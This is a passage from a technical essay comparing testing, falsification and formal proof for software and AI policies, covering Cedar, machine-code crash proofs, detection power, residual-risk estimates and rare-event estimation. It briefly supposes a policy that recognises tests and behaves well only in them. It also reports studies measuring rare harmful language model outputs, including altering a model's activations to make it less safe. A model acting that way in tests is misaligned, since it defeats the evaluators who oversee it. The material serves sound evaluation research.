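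For the safety tests, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and kept only those where both the image and the instruction were needed to see the danger. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. When the team recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

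Choromanski and colleagues do not say what proportion of the unsafe videos they reproduced, so these examples can't be compared with the 5 out of 8 from the track tests. They also do not report real trials of hazardous scenes that looked safe in the video, which would be needed to find out how many dangers the model misses. Missed dangers are a serious risk with learned simulators, as in the earlier example of simulated walking robots that almost never fell.

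Veo also has visible faults. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another, and contact with small objects is often unrealistic. For now, Veo is better suited to comparing policies and suggesting scenes for real tests than to estimating how often a robot will fail.

### What the formal parts contributed

None of these experiments needed a proof, and most did not use a formal specification either.

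| System tested | Definition of failure | Source of the situations |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Two distance limits | Mostly a statistical model of air traffic |
| Racing car and humanoid | Hitting a wall or falling | Random tracks and starting poses |
| TaxiNet | Temporal-logic formula | Scenic program |
| Car and pedestrian dummy | Temporal-logic formula | Scenic program |
| Car in virtual traffic | A crash | Traffic model based on recorded driving |
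| Robot arms | Human judgement | Edited images and written instructions |

Even where researchers wrote a formula, a few lines of ordinary code could have replaced it. In the track study, the robustness score was the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, minus 2.5 metres. Corso and colleagues note that testers commonly use a distance like this directly when the requirement is to avoid a collision. An ordinary simulator with a hand-written penalty would very probably have found the same failures.

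Scenic was more useful than the formulas, particularly for TaxiNet. The same short program generated the tests and the new training images, and changing a few probabilities in it produced extra images of the crossing. A programmer could have got the same results by controlling X-Plane with an ordinary script, so Scenic only saved work, and neither study measured how much.

The probabilities were the most valuable part of the models used to test ACAS X and the car in virtual traffic. They let the ACAS X search favour plausible manoeuvres, and let Feng and colleagues use crashes in deliberately dangerous traffic to calculate the crash rate in normal traffic. Both are world models in guaranteed-safe AI's sense, but the researchers fitted them to data for use in simulation, not for proof.

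The robot tests show where a formal specification would be hardest to write. A rule against closing a laptop on a pair of scissors is easy to state once someone has thought of the hazard, but the team wanted to find such hazards without listing them all beforehand.

Written specifications matter more when engineers have many requirements for one system, because a program can turn each formula into a score without anyone designing a separate penalty. Research on falsifying control systems usually involves many requirements per system, and developers compare their tools on shared simulation models, including at an annual competition called ARCH-COMP. Waga's tool found violations of more requirements on average than Breach, an established falsification tool, and handled growing numbers of requirements much better. It reuses what it has learned about the system from one requirement when it searches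 for violations of the next. These comparisons measure how well the tools search a model, not whether the failures would occur in a real machine.

A temporal-logic specification also allows a guarantee that a hand-written penalty could not. If the specification holds in simulation with enough margin, and real trajectories always stay within a known distance of simulated ones, it also holds in reality. In the track study, Fremont and colleagues measured that distance by simulating four of the runs again and taking the worst deviation in position or timing. It averaged between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, depending on the run, which is far too much to guarantee a separation of 2.5 metres.

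## When one specification serves both tests and proofs, which finds more errors?

The simulations in the track study could not support a guarantee because real and simulated trajectories differed too much. Ordinary software has almost no such gap, because its code determines what it does and the same code runs in tests and in use. Some software teams have also used one formal model for both tests and proofs, so we can compare how many errors each method found.

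### Testing code against a rule or a model

Property-based testing checks code against a rule that should hold for every input. A program generates many random inputs and reports any that break the rule. For a function that reverses a list, the rule might be that reversing a list twice gives back the original. The tester doesn't have to work out the correct output for each input in advance. This is falsification applied to code, with the rule as the specification.

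Differential testing runs two programs that should behave identically on the same inputs and looks for differences. One can be an executable model, a short version of the program written to be easy to read and reason about. Engineers prove theorems about the model, then test whether the production code agrees with it. If the two always agree, the theorems also hold for the production code, but tests can confirm agreement only on the inputs they try.

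Chen, Rizkallah and colleagues (2022), in *Property-Based Testing*, wrote tests that mirror the proof they would eventually need. Suppose the specification allows a set of results A(i) for input i, and the code returns c(i). The test picks an i at random and checks that

some result in A(i) corresponds to c(i).

A test checks that code meets its specification on particular inputs, while a proof has to show this for every input. Researchers tried using one specification for both on BilbyFs, a file system with a complete formal specification but only a partial proof, and found errors in both the code and the specification.

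They could not run the specification exactly as the proof used it, though, because one of its rules lets the clock return any time not earlier than the last one recorded, and a computer cannot list infinitely many possible times. They wrote a second, more concrete specification for the tests. When people say that one specification serves both tests and proofs, there are often two closely related ones.

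### Amazon's Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application, for example that interns may not create task lists. Its authoriser decides whether to allow each request, and its validator checks the rules beforehand for mistakes that would cause an error when somebody makes a request.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon used a formal model of both parts. The model has 1,673 lines of Lean, while the production code has 15,693 lines of Rust. The team proved seven properties of the model, including that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it, and that rules which pass the validator never cause a type error. The proofs took 5,714 lines. The team also tested the production code every day on random rules and requests, running most tests on millions of inputs.

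| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove properties of the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model | 10 |
| Testing the Rust code for a property that the team later proved in Lean | 3 |
| Testing the parser and formatter, which have no Lean model | 8 |

Tests found 21 errors and proofs found 4. Of the 21, 13 came from tests that relied on the formal work, using either the model or a property written for a proof. The other 8 came from ordinary property-based tests, such as printing a rule, reading it back in and checking that it had not changed.

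Some of the ten differences between the model and the code were more serious than others. Two were only different names for the same function. A third was an error in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. In a fourth, the model and the code measured the length of text in different units, and Amazon dropped the feature from the language because the team decided it would confuse users.

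One of the four errors from the proof work would have been very hard to find by testing. The validator never finished on certain inputs, which the team discovered while writing the proof of termination that Lean requires for every function. The random tests had missed the error because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input. If one input in a trillion triggers an error, a team that tests ten million inputs a day will wait about 270 years on average to see it.

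Tests also missed errors because they only cover the inputs that the generator produces. Cedar's generator produced only grammatically correct rules, so it never exposed the parser's faults in handling malformed ones. Even among correct rules, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", which exercises very little code. A newer generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

The totals aren't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the proofs covered a small model and the tests covered the much larger production code, written in Rust. A proof about the model can't reveal an error that exists only in the Rust code. Amazon has kept both methods, and according to the Lean website, it releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and differential tests are all up to date.

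Another Amazon project similarly applied an exhaustive method to a small program and a sampling method to a large one. According to Disselkoen and colleagues, Bornholt and co-authors (2021) wrote a simple Rust model of ShardStore, which stores data for Amazon's S3 cloud service, and used the model as the reference for differential tests of the real storage node. They also proved properties of the simplified code with stateless model checking, in which a tool systematically explores the different orders in which a program's concurrent steps can run.

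### Testing the specification itself

Proving a program correct is of little use if the specification is wrong. Suppose a specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the right answer is 8, but the sum, 16, also meets the specification. A program that adds up positive numbers could therefore have a machine-checked proof of correctness without finding the largest one. The specification should also require the result to be in the list.

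A test can quickly show that a specification is too weak. A program generates a few lists, takes the right answers from a reference implementation, and checks whether the specification also accepts wrong ones. The engineer can instead try to prove symbolically that, for every possible list, only one answer meets the specification. If that proof fails, the engineer still doesn't know whether the specification is too weak or the prover was not good enough, whereas a test that finds the weakness returns a specific list and wrong answer.

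Feng and Sergey compared property-based testing with symbolic proof on Lean specifications written by language models, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Proofs and Intuitions, 2026). Testing took fewer resources and, to their surprise, was better at detecting problems. It also flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications published in widely cited benchmarks for verified code as too weak. An AI system could earn full marks on such a benchmark with a program that is proved to meet its specification but still does the wrong thing.

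A specification can also be precise and still describe the wrong behaviour. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports that Amazon replaced an authorisation engine written in Java with one written for verification from the start. A proof showed that the new code met its specification, but only tests could check that the specification matched the service customers already relied on, so engineers compared the new engine with real behaviour on about 10^15 production samples.

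In a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Kim (2026) proposed using both tests and proofs on every candidate property. A property that passes testing on a real system is a conjecture worth trying to prove. If a property has already been proved, it must also hold in the real system, and a test can check this.

Tests can also be converted into specifications. Galois' *FVSpec*, a benchmark that ARIA funded, uses language models to translate thousands of property-based tests from real Python projects into Lean statements, leaving the proofs for AI systems to fill in. The translation is difficult because it requires modelling Python's behaviour in Lean and working out which general rule the programmer had in mind. But it makes use of specifications that programmers have already written without thinking of them as formal.

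### Proofs that found what years of testing missed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and its partner Theorem did this on a much larger scale in October 2026. They began with libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library.

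Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted these test programs into formal specifications. The test "run this input and see whether the program crashes" became the claim that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of these inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only sample them. Claude then tried to prove the claim for the compiled machine code.

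Claude produced proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, which are checks that programmers put in their own code.

Some programs first needed repairs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Fuzzing had missed hundreds of them, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the library write past the end of the memory set aside for them, an error that attackers can often exploit. Claude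 also prepared fixes.

The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read them, because a small program checks every step. According to Anthropic, verification took experts years and was impractical for most real projects before AI could do this work.

There are several limits:

- The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the 239 entry points reach, and a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing still passes.
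- They don't cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries loaded while the program is running, or faults in the hardware.
- They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most deployed software runs on other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.

The last of these may not remain a serious obstacle. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a much more common family of processors that is also harder to model. In November 2026, Google researchers went beyond crashes in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), using AI agents to prove security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor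 description, and an error in those lines could make the result misleading.

In another part of Anthropic and Theorem's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The team still needed tests to find out whether real Python behaves the same way, so it ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

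Testing can also find errors in software already proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the compiled program needs to run, which the proof did not cover.

### Why the two counts differ

Cedar's tests found about five times as many errors as its proofs, while Anthropic's proofs found hundreds that tests had missed. Much of the difference comes from the order of the work, because the second method can find only the errors that the first one missed. Amazon tested Cedar while still writing it, when there were plenty of easy errors to find. OSS-Fuzz had been testing its libraries for years, so most of the easy crashes were gone before Claude started.

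Which method finds more errors also depends on what counts as an error. A completed proof can't miss an error of the kind it covers, so testing couldn't have found more crashes at those 239 entry points. Cedar's tests looked for many kinds of error, including lost comments and misread text, in code that nobody had modelled.

It is also unclear how much the proofs themselves contributed. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find bugs in most software. Claude might have found many of the same errors by spending the same effort reading the code, without attempting a proof. Anthropic's later *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which make software break its own intended rules without crashing, and found that the simplest worked best.

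Writing a formal model can expose errors even if no proof follows. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They attribute such results to having to spell out behaviour and assumptions. They add that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing before anyone completes a proof, but warn that a run like this does not establish that the code is correct.

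### From software to AI policies

A trained policy is software too, and its weights determine exactly what it outputs. But nobody has an exact model of what happens in the world after that or, for most tasks, a definition of the right output. Few rules about driving are as simple as the rule that libexpat should never write outside its own memory, whatever file it reads.

Proof is strongest when it covers every input, but that coverage is worth less when the model describes traffic. The RISC-V model describes a processor that engineers built to follow a written standard, so a proof that covers every input in the model covers nearly everything the real chip will do. Traffic follows no such standard, so a proof attempt that considers every trajectory in a traffic model may stall on counterexamples that could not happen on a real road, and a completed proof may leave out real dangers. The policy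 is also harder to reason about. Programmers usually have reasons for believing that each step of their code is safe, and a prover can reconstruct and check those reasons, but a neural network's weights don't come with any.

Cedar's success with differential testing doesn't carry over directly to driving either, because it relied on a short, readable program that gave the right answer for every request. Nobody has a program like that for steering a car through every scene, and anyone who did would probably use it to drive the car rather than to test another system.

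Engineers can still use differential testing on the world model by replaying recorded journeys in the simulator, with the same starting positions and actions, and looking for places where the predicted outcome differs from the recorded one. Amazon did something similar with its 10^15 production samples. However, this only works for recorded situations, and the most dangerous situations are usually rare.

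Testing the specification is least affected by the change, because it doesn't depend on an exact model of the world. The battery specification used earlier has the same kind of weakness as the one for the largest number. It requires the charge to stay at 3 or more, so a policy that adds 3 every hour would always meet it, even while overfilling the battery. An engineer who looked through some of the passing trajectories would soon notice the overfilling. A reference program can automatically identify wrong answers for a list of numbers, but a person has to judge the behaviour of most policies, which is slower. Specifications for driving or running a power grid probably also need this testing more. If about one in ten published specifications for ordinary programs was too weak, these are unlikely to be better.

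Complete systems also need testing, even when their parts have been proved correct. The flaw in Lean's runtime was in code that the proof didn't cover, and eight of Cedar's errors were in code that had no model. In a self-driving car, such code might include the camera's driver software or the program that turns the policy's commands into braking.

Software libraries and neural networks differ even more in how they are repaired. Claude could patch a faulty library and then prove the patched version safe. Retraining a network can change its behaviour everywhere, as it did when extra images of the runway crossing made TaxiNet worse overall, so each retrained policy is in effect a new program. Chen and colleagues observe that a proof may need major changes whenever the code changes, while property-based tests need a developer's attention only when the specification changes. This is a strong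 practical reason to begin with tests when developers retrain a policy often.

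## What does a search that finds no failure establish?

When engineers test a policy after each retraining and find no failure, what they can conclude depends on how they chose the runs and on what else they know about the policy. A batch of random simulations supports only a modest claim about how often the policy fails, while a grid of simulations can amount to a proof if the engineers know that the score changes slowly between the grid points. All these claims are about behaviour in the world model, so errors in the model add to the risk.

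### Random runs

Suppose a tester draws n trajectories at random, independently and with the probabilities the model gives them, and none of them fails. If the policy's true probability of failure is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter version, about 3.7/n, because it divides the 5% between an upper and a lower bound.

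*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

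The bound also assumes that conditions in use will be like those in the tests. The same paper points out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. Nondeterminism causes a similar problem, because the tester has to choose probabilities that the model doesn't supply. The warehouse robot described earlier hits a shelf 0.1% of the time on a dry floor and 0.8% on a wet one. A tester who simulates only dry floors has a 61% chance of getting 500 runs without a collision, and would then report a bound of 0.6%, which is too low for a wet floor.

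Training and testing policies until one passes also weakens the evidence. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure. If developers train and test 20 such policies, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, which they will then release.

Engineers can sometimes get a strong bound from far fewer runs by testing components separately. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian at most once in a thousand times, and they fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million times. Testing this takes about 3,000 runs without a miss for each sensor, instead of three million for the pair. But fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and tests of each sensor alone won't show how often that happens.

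The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search guided by the robustness score, because such a search chooses each run based on earlier ones and doesn't try situations as often as they would occur in use. Suppose it gets stuck at one junction and runs 3,000 almost identical tests of a car meeting a cyclist there, without a crash. The formula would give a bound of 0.1%, even if the car crashes at all the other junctions. The bound can also be too high, because 3,000 runs in the most dangerous situations may reveal much more than 3,000 random ones. A simple remedy is to finish the search, stop changing the policy, and then do a separate batch of random runs, to which the bound does apply.

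### Detection power

Testers can also ask how likely the search was to find a fault. The detection power q is the probability that a search finds a failure, given that one exists. If the policy was unsafe with probability u before the search, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is still unsafe after a clean result:

u(1 − q) / (u(1 − q) + 1 − u).

Suppose three in ten policies that reach this stage are unsafe, so u is 0.3. A clean search with a detection power of 0.8 lowers the probability that a policy is unsafe to 0.079, while one with a detection power of 0.5 lowers it only to 0.18. These are probabilities that the policy has any fault at all, whereas the 3/n bound is on how often it fails.

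Testers can estimate q by planting a different known fault in each of several copies of the policy, running the same search on every copy with the same budget, and counting how many faults it finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, the estimate is 0.8. But 20 faults is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94. The probability that the policy is still unsafe could then be from 0.02 to 0.16.

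To reduce the probability from 0.3 to 0.001, q would have to be about 0.998. By the same reasoning as for random runs, testers would need to plant about 1,300 faults and find all of them to show that q is that high.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. People plant the faults they can imagine, and they have usually designed the search with the same faults in mind. Real faults that remain late in development are also the ones that earlier tests missed.

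In the battery example, a planted fault can be much easier to find than the late meter. An engineer might plant a fault by making the policy add 1 unit instead of 2 when the reading is at least 4. This altered policy fails in about 28% of random three-hour runs, so 100 runs would almost certainly expose the fault. The late meter causes a failure in only 0.1% of runs, so 100 runs have about a 10% chance of exposing it. An engineer who relied on the planted fault would take q to be nearly 1 and conclude from a clean result that the policy was almost certainly safe. But if the only likely faults caused failures as rarely as the late meter does, a clean result would lower the probability that the policy was unsafe only from 0.3 to 0.28.

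Faults that arose naturally are probably a better guide. Testers can run the search on older versions of the policy whose faults were discovered later. Even these faults may be too easy to find, since early versions tend to fail more often, as the humanoid and racing-car policies did. If a policy recognised tests and behaved well only in them, q would be close to zero.

A second search helps only if it can find faults that the first one missed. Suppose the probability of a fault is 0.3 and each search has a detection power of 0.8. If the searches' misses are independent, two clean results reduce that probability to 0.017. If both searches miss the same faults, the probability stays at 0.079, where the first clean result left it.

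### Counting behaviours seen only once

Software testers have a way to estimate the remaining risk without planting anything. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

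Böhme suggests borrowing a method from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. In software testing, a "species" might be a piece of code that a test reaches. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test will reveal something new is

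f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests. If no test has exposed an error, this is also an estimated upper bound on the probability that the next one will, because an error would be a new species.

Suppose 10,000 tests have produced 20 behaviours once each and another 10 twice each. The estimated probability that the next test will produce a new behaviour is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Böhme's other formulas give estimates that about 20 behaviours remain unseen and that another 10,000 tests would reduce the 0.2% to about 0.07%. The testers can then decide whether that reduction justifies running the extra tests.

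For independent random runs, the 3/n bound is often lower than the Good–Turing estimate, because it counts only failures and the estimate also includes new behaviour that is harmless. Here the bound would be 0.03%. Counting species is more useful for deciding whether to continue the search, and researchers have adapted it to guided searches.

Risk estimates need a correction for guided searches, because these searches get better at finding errors as they go. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, study fuzzers that build new tests from earlier ones that reached new code. Estimators designed for random tests greatly underestimate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusts these estimates may stop too early, since reaching the intended level of risk could take orders of magnitude more testing. According to *STADS* (2018), which introduced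 the species method, this bias is large at the start and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a part of the program that no earlier test had reached, and covers about a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They count the tests that contain a piece of code seen only once, rather than counting the pieces themselves, and get 3/100. For the database program SQLite, the true probability of finding something new fell below one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. Their estimate fell below that level after 7 minutes, and the Good–Turing estimate took almost six hours.

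Both estimates are still far above the actual risk of a bug, because most new behaviour is harmless. In four programs with known bugs, the new method overestimated the risk by a factor of roughly 40 to 350. That errs on the safe side, but testers who wait for a low estimate will do a lot of unnecessary testing.

These methods don't transfer easily to a trained policy. A neural network usually runs the same code whatever its input, so tracking which code each test reaches reveals little. Testers would have to define species by events in the trajectory, such as which car gives way at a junction. If they choose only ten broad categories, each will soon appear many times and the estimated risk will fall to zero, however many dangerous situations remain untested within them. The estimate is also for the next test, and applies directly to the next journey only if the tests resemble real journeys.

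### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A batch of random runs with no failures gives only an upper bound on the probability of failure. Other methods estimate the probability itself by making failures common in simulation and then correcting the estimate for this.

One of these is importance sampling, which Feng and colleagues used to estimate crash rates from deliberately dangerous traffic. The tester draws k trajectories x₁, …, x_k from an altered distribution g instead of the model's own distribution p, and computes

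(1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the battery example, a demand of 3 has probability 0.1 each hour, and the only failing sequence is 3, 3, 3. Suppose the tester raises that probability to 0.5. About 100 of 800 runs will then fail. Each failure gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008, so the estimate is 100 × 0.008 / 800 = 0.001, which is correct. With the original probabilities, 800 runs would most likely have produced one failure or none.

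The altered distribution has to include every kind of failure, and often enough for it to be likely to appear in the test runs. Suppose the battery also has a wire that comes loose and empties it in 0.2% of runs, independently of demand, so that the true probability of failure is about 0.3%. If the altered simulation leaves out this fault, the estimate will stay near 0.1% however many runs the tester adds. If the simulation includes the fault but makes the wire come loose only once in 100,000 runs, the method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is right. But more than 99% of 800-run campaigns will never include a loose wire and will still give an estimate of about 0.1%. In the rare campaign that includes one, that run will add about 25 percentage points to the estimate on average.

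Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to choose an altered distribution. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps towards it. Let b₁ > b₂ > … > b_m = 0 be falling thresholds for the robustness score ρ. Then

P(ρ ≤ 0) = P(ρ ≤ b₁) × P(ρ ≤ b₂ given ρ ≤ b₁) × … × P(ρ ≤ 0 given ρ ≤ b_{m−1}).

A version that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes chooses the thresholds as it goes:

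1. Run a population of random trajectories, say 1,000.
2. Keep the lowest-scoring tenth and set the threshold so that only these meet it.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a score back above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a reasonable share of the population fails.

If the method passes five thresholds and 100 of the last 1,000 trajectories fail, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 100/1,000, or one in a million. The estimate takes about 6,000 runs if one change per copy is enough, while 6,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no failure.

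Splitting can miss a kind of failure if the score doesn't fall before it happens. For example, a car might sometimes drift slowly towards cyclists and sometimes swerve because of a sensor glitch. Drifting lowers the score gradually, so splitting keeps those trajectories each round. A trajectory that is one small change away from a swerve may still have a high score, and if it does, splitting will discard it in the first round. The final estimate then covers only drifting, even if swerving is more common.

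Small populations make this more likely. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each level can make the estimate substantially wrong. Timing can also cause errors. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) found that earlier ways of measuring progress towards a failure didn't work when the failure depended on an unlikely delay, and proposes a measure that accounts for the state of each timer.

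Repeating an estimate of the probability of failure may not reveal that it missed a kind of failure, because every repetition can miss the same kind and the results will then agree closely. If a separate falsification search finds a counterexample unlike any of the failures the estimate was based on, the estimate is probably too low.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies these ideas to language models, which receive so many queries that very rare behaviour will eventually occur. It uses a sample of queries to predict how a model will behave over a much larger number. The researchers measure the probability that each sampled query produces a given bad behaviour, such as revealing how to make a dangerous chemical. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that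 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will almost always pass one test.

The method then extrapolates from how the worst queries change as the sample grows. Suppose the lowest probability is 10⁻⁴ among the top 1% of queries and 10⁻³ among the top 0.1%. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in sample size multiplies it by 0.75 again. The next exponents are −2.25 and −1.69, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 2%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives general conditions under which this pattern holds. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest values in the sample.

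When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that extrapolated from the average query was too low 72% of the time. The experiments forecast results for at most 1,000 times as many queries as were sampled, and they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the sample, which would not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

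Measuring each query's probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the total probability of all harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration by importance sampling. They also mix in the original model's probabilities so that every answer the original model could give remains possible. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

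Their results show that a single clean test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once. When each was tried 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request also made a large difference, even when the new wording wasn't meant to trick the model. In one case, the probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

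Other methods need only query access to a model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses multilevel splitting to estimate how often prompts produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 queries. The prompts are artificial, generated with the help of a second language model, and the estimates depend heavily on the choice of that model. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often real users will see the behaviour. *SCARCE* (2026) combines splitting with anytime-valid statistics, which let testers check the results as they go and stop at any time.

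A language model also assigns a probability to every answer it might give, which allows a different kind of bound. For a given prompt, Nazeri and colleagues search for answers that their classifier labels harmful and add up the probabilities of those they find. The model's probability of giving such an answer is certain to be at least this total, regardless of the search method. But if the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any model.

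### Covering every possibility

To rule out failures between the tested points, an engineer needs to know how quickly the score can change as the inputs change. Suppose the inputs to a simulation are three numbers between 0 and 1, and changing each of them by at most d never changes the robustness score by more than d. The engineer divides the cube of inputs into cubes with sides of 0.2 and runs one simulation at the centre of each. Every input is then within 0.1 of a tested one in each direction. If all the tested scores are above 0.1, every other score must be above zero, which proves the policy safe in the model.

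With three inputs, this requires 5³ = 125 simulations. With 24 inputs, it requires 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take nearly two million years at a thousand simulations a second.

The number of simulations needed also depends on the safety margin. If the scores are just above 0.01, the spacing has to be 0.02, and three inputs need 125,000 simulations. If the score at the centre of the whole cube is above 0.5, that one simulation proves the policy safe, even with 24 inputs. A good procedure would therefore start with large cubes and divide only those whose scores are too low to rule out a failure.

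The hard part is proving the limit on how quickly the score can change. A sample of runs can't prove it, because the sample may miss the steepest change. The limit also tends to grow with the number of inputs. If a battery's policy always adds the same amount of charge, raising demand by 0.1 in each of 24 hours lowers the final charge by 2.4, so the allowed change in the score would be 24 times as large as in the example.

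Some policies have no such limit. Böhme cites Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but software can behave quite differently on two almost identical inputs. The battery policy does this near a reading of 4, where a tiny change makes it add 3 units instead of 2. Engineers can sometimes handle such a jump by analysing each side separately, but a large neural network may have far too many steep changes for that.

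A search can also bound the probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of the trajectories it has shown to be safe. In the three-hour battery example, the eight sequences without a demand of 3 have a total probability of 0.729. Once the engineer has shown that all eight are safe, the policy can fail with probability at most 0.271. Checking the 12 sequences with a single demand of 3 reduces this to 0.028, and checking the six with two reduces it to 0.001. The one remaining sequence, 3, 3, 3, does fail, so the bound is exact. This method works well when a few trajectories account for most of the probability, but badly for driving, where every trajectory is extremely unlikely.

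### What "correct in the limit" is worth

These differences correspond to levels 6, 7 and 8 of the verifier scale. Methods at levels 6 and 7 are correct only in the limit, while level 8 adds a formula for how much the search has not yet covered at any moment, like the shrinking bound in the battery example.

A method that is correct in the limit has no permanent blind spot. This rules out some poor methods, such as a search over fixed control points that could never produce the brief input jump a failure requires. But correctness in the limit puts no bound on how long the method has to run. A verifier that reported a failure probability of zero for its first billion runs and only then began to sample would still be correct in the limit.

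Importance sampling shows that this is a practical problem. With the loose wire included, the estimate converges to the true probability as the number of runs grows, but after 800 runs it is almost always about a third of the true value.

After a finite run, a simple method with a known rate of convergence can therefore support a stronger claim than a sophisticated method without one. The 3,000 random runs without a failure put the probability of failure below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A level 7 search with the same number of runs is more likely to find a failure, but if it finds none, the guarantee that it is eventually correct doesn't provide a bound. Testers can use the guided search to find and repair faults, then use random runs for the final estimate.

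### When the model is wrong

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple bound for the risk that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, reality follows the model for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A policy proved safe in the model is therefore safe in reality with at least that probability. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. The actual probability of safety may be higher, because many errors in a model are harmless.

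The same calculation works for a search. If the policy fails in the model with probability at most δ, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n − δ. The table shows the result for 100 steps with ε = 0.001.

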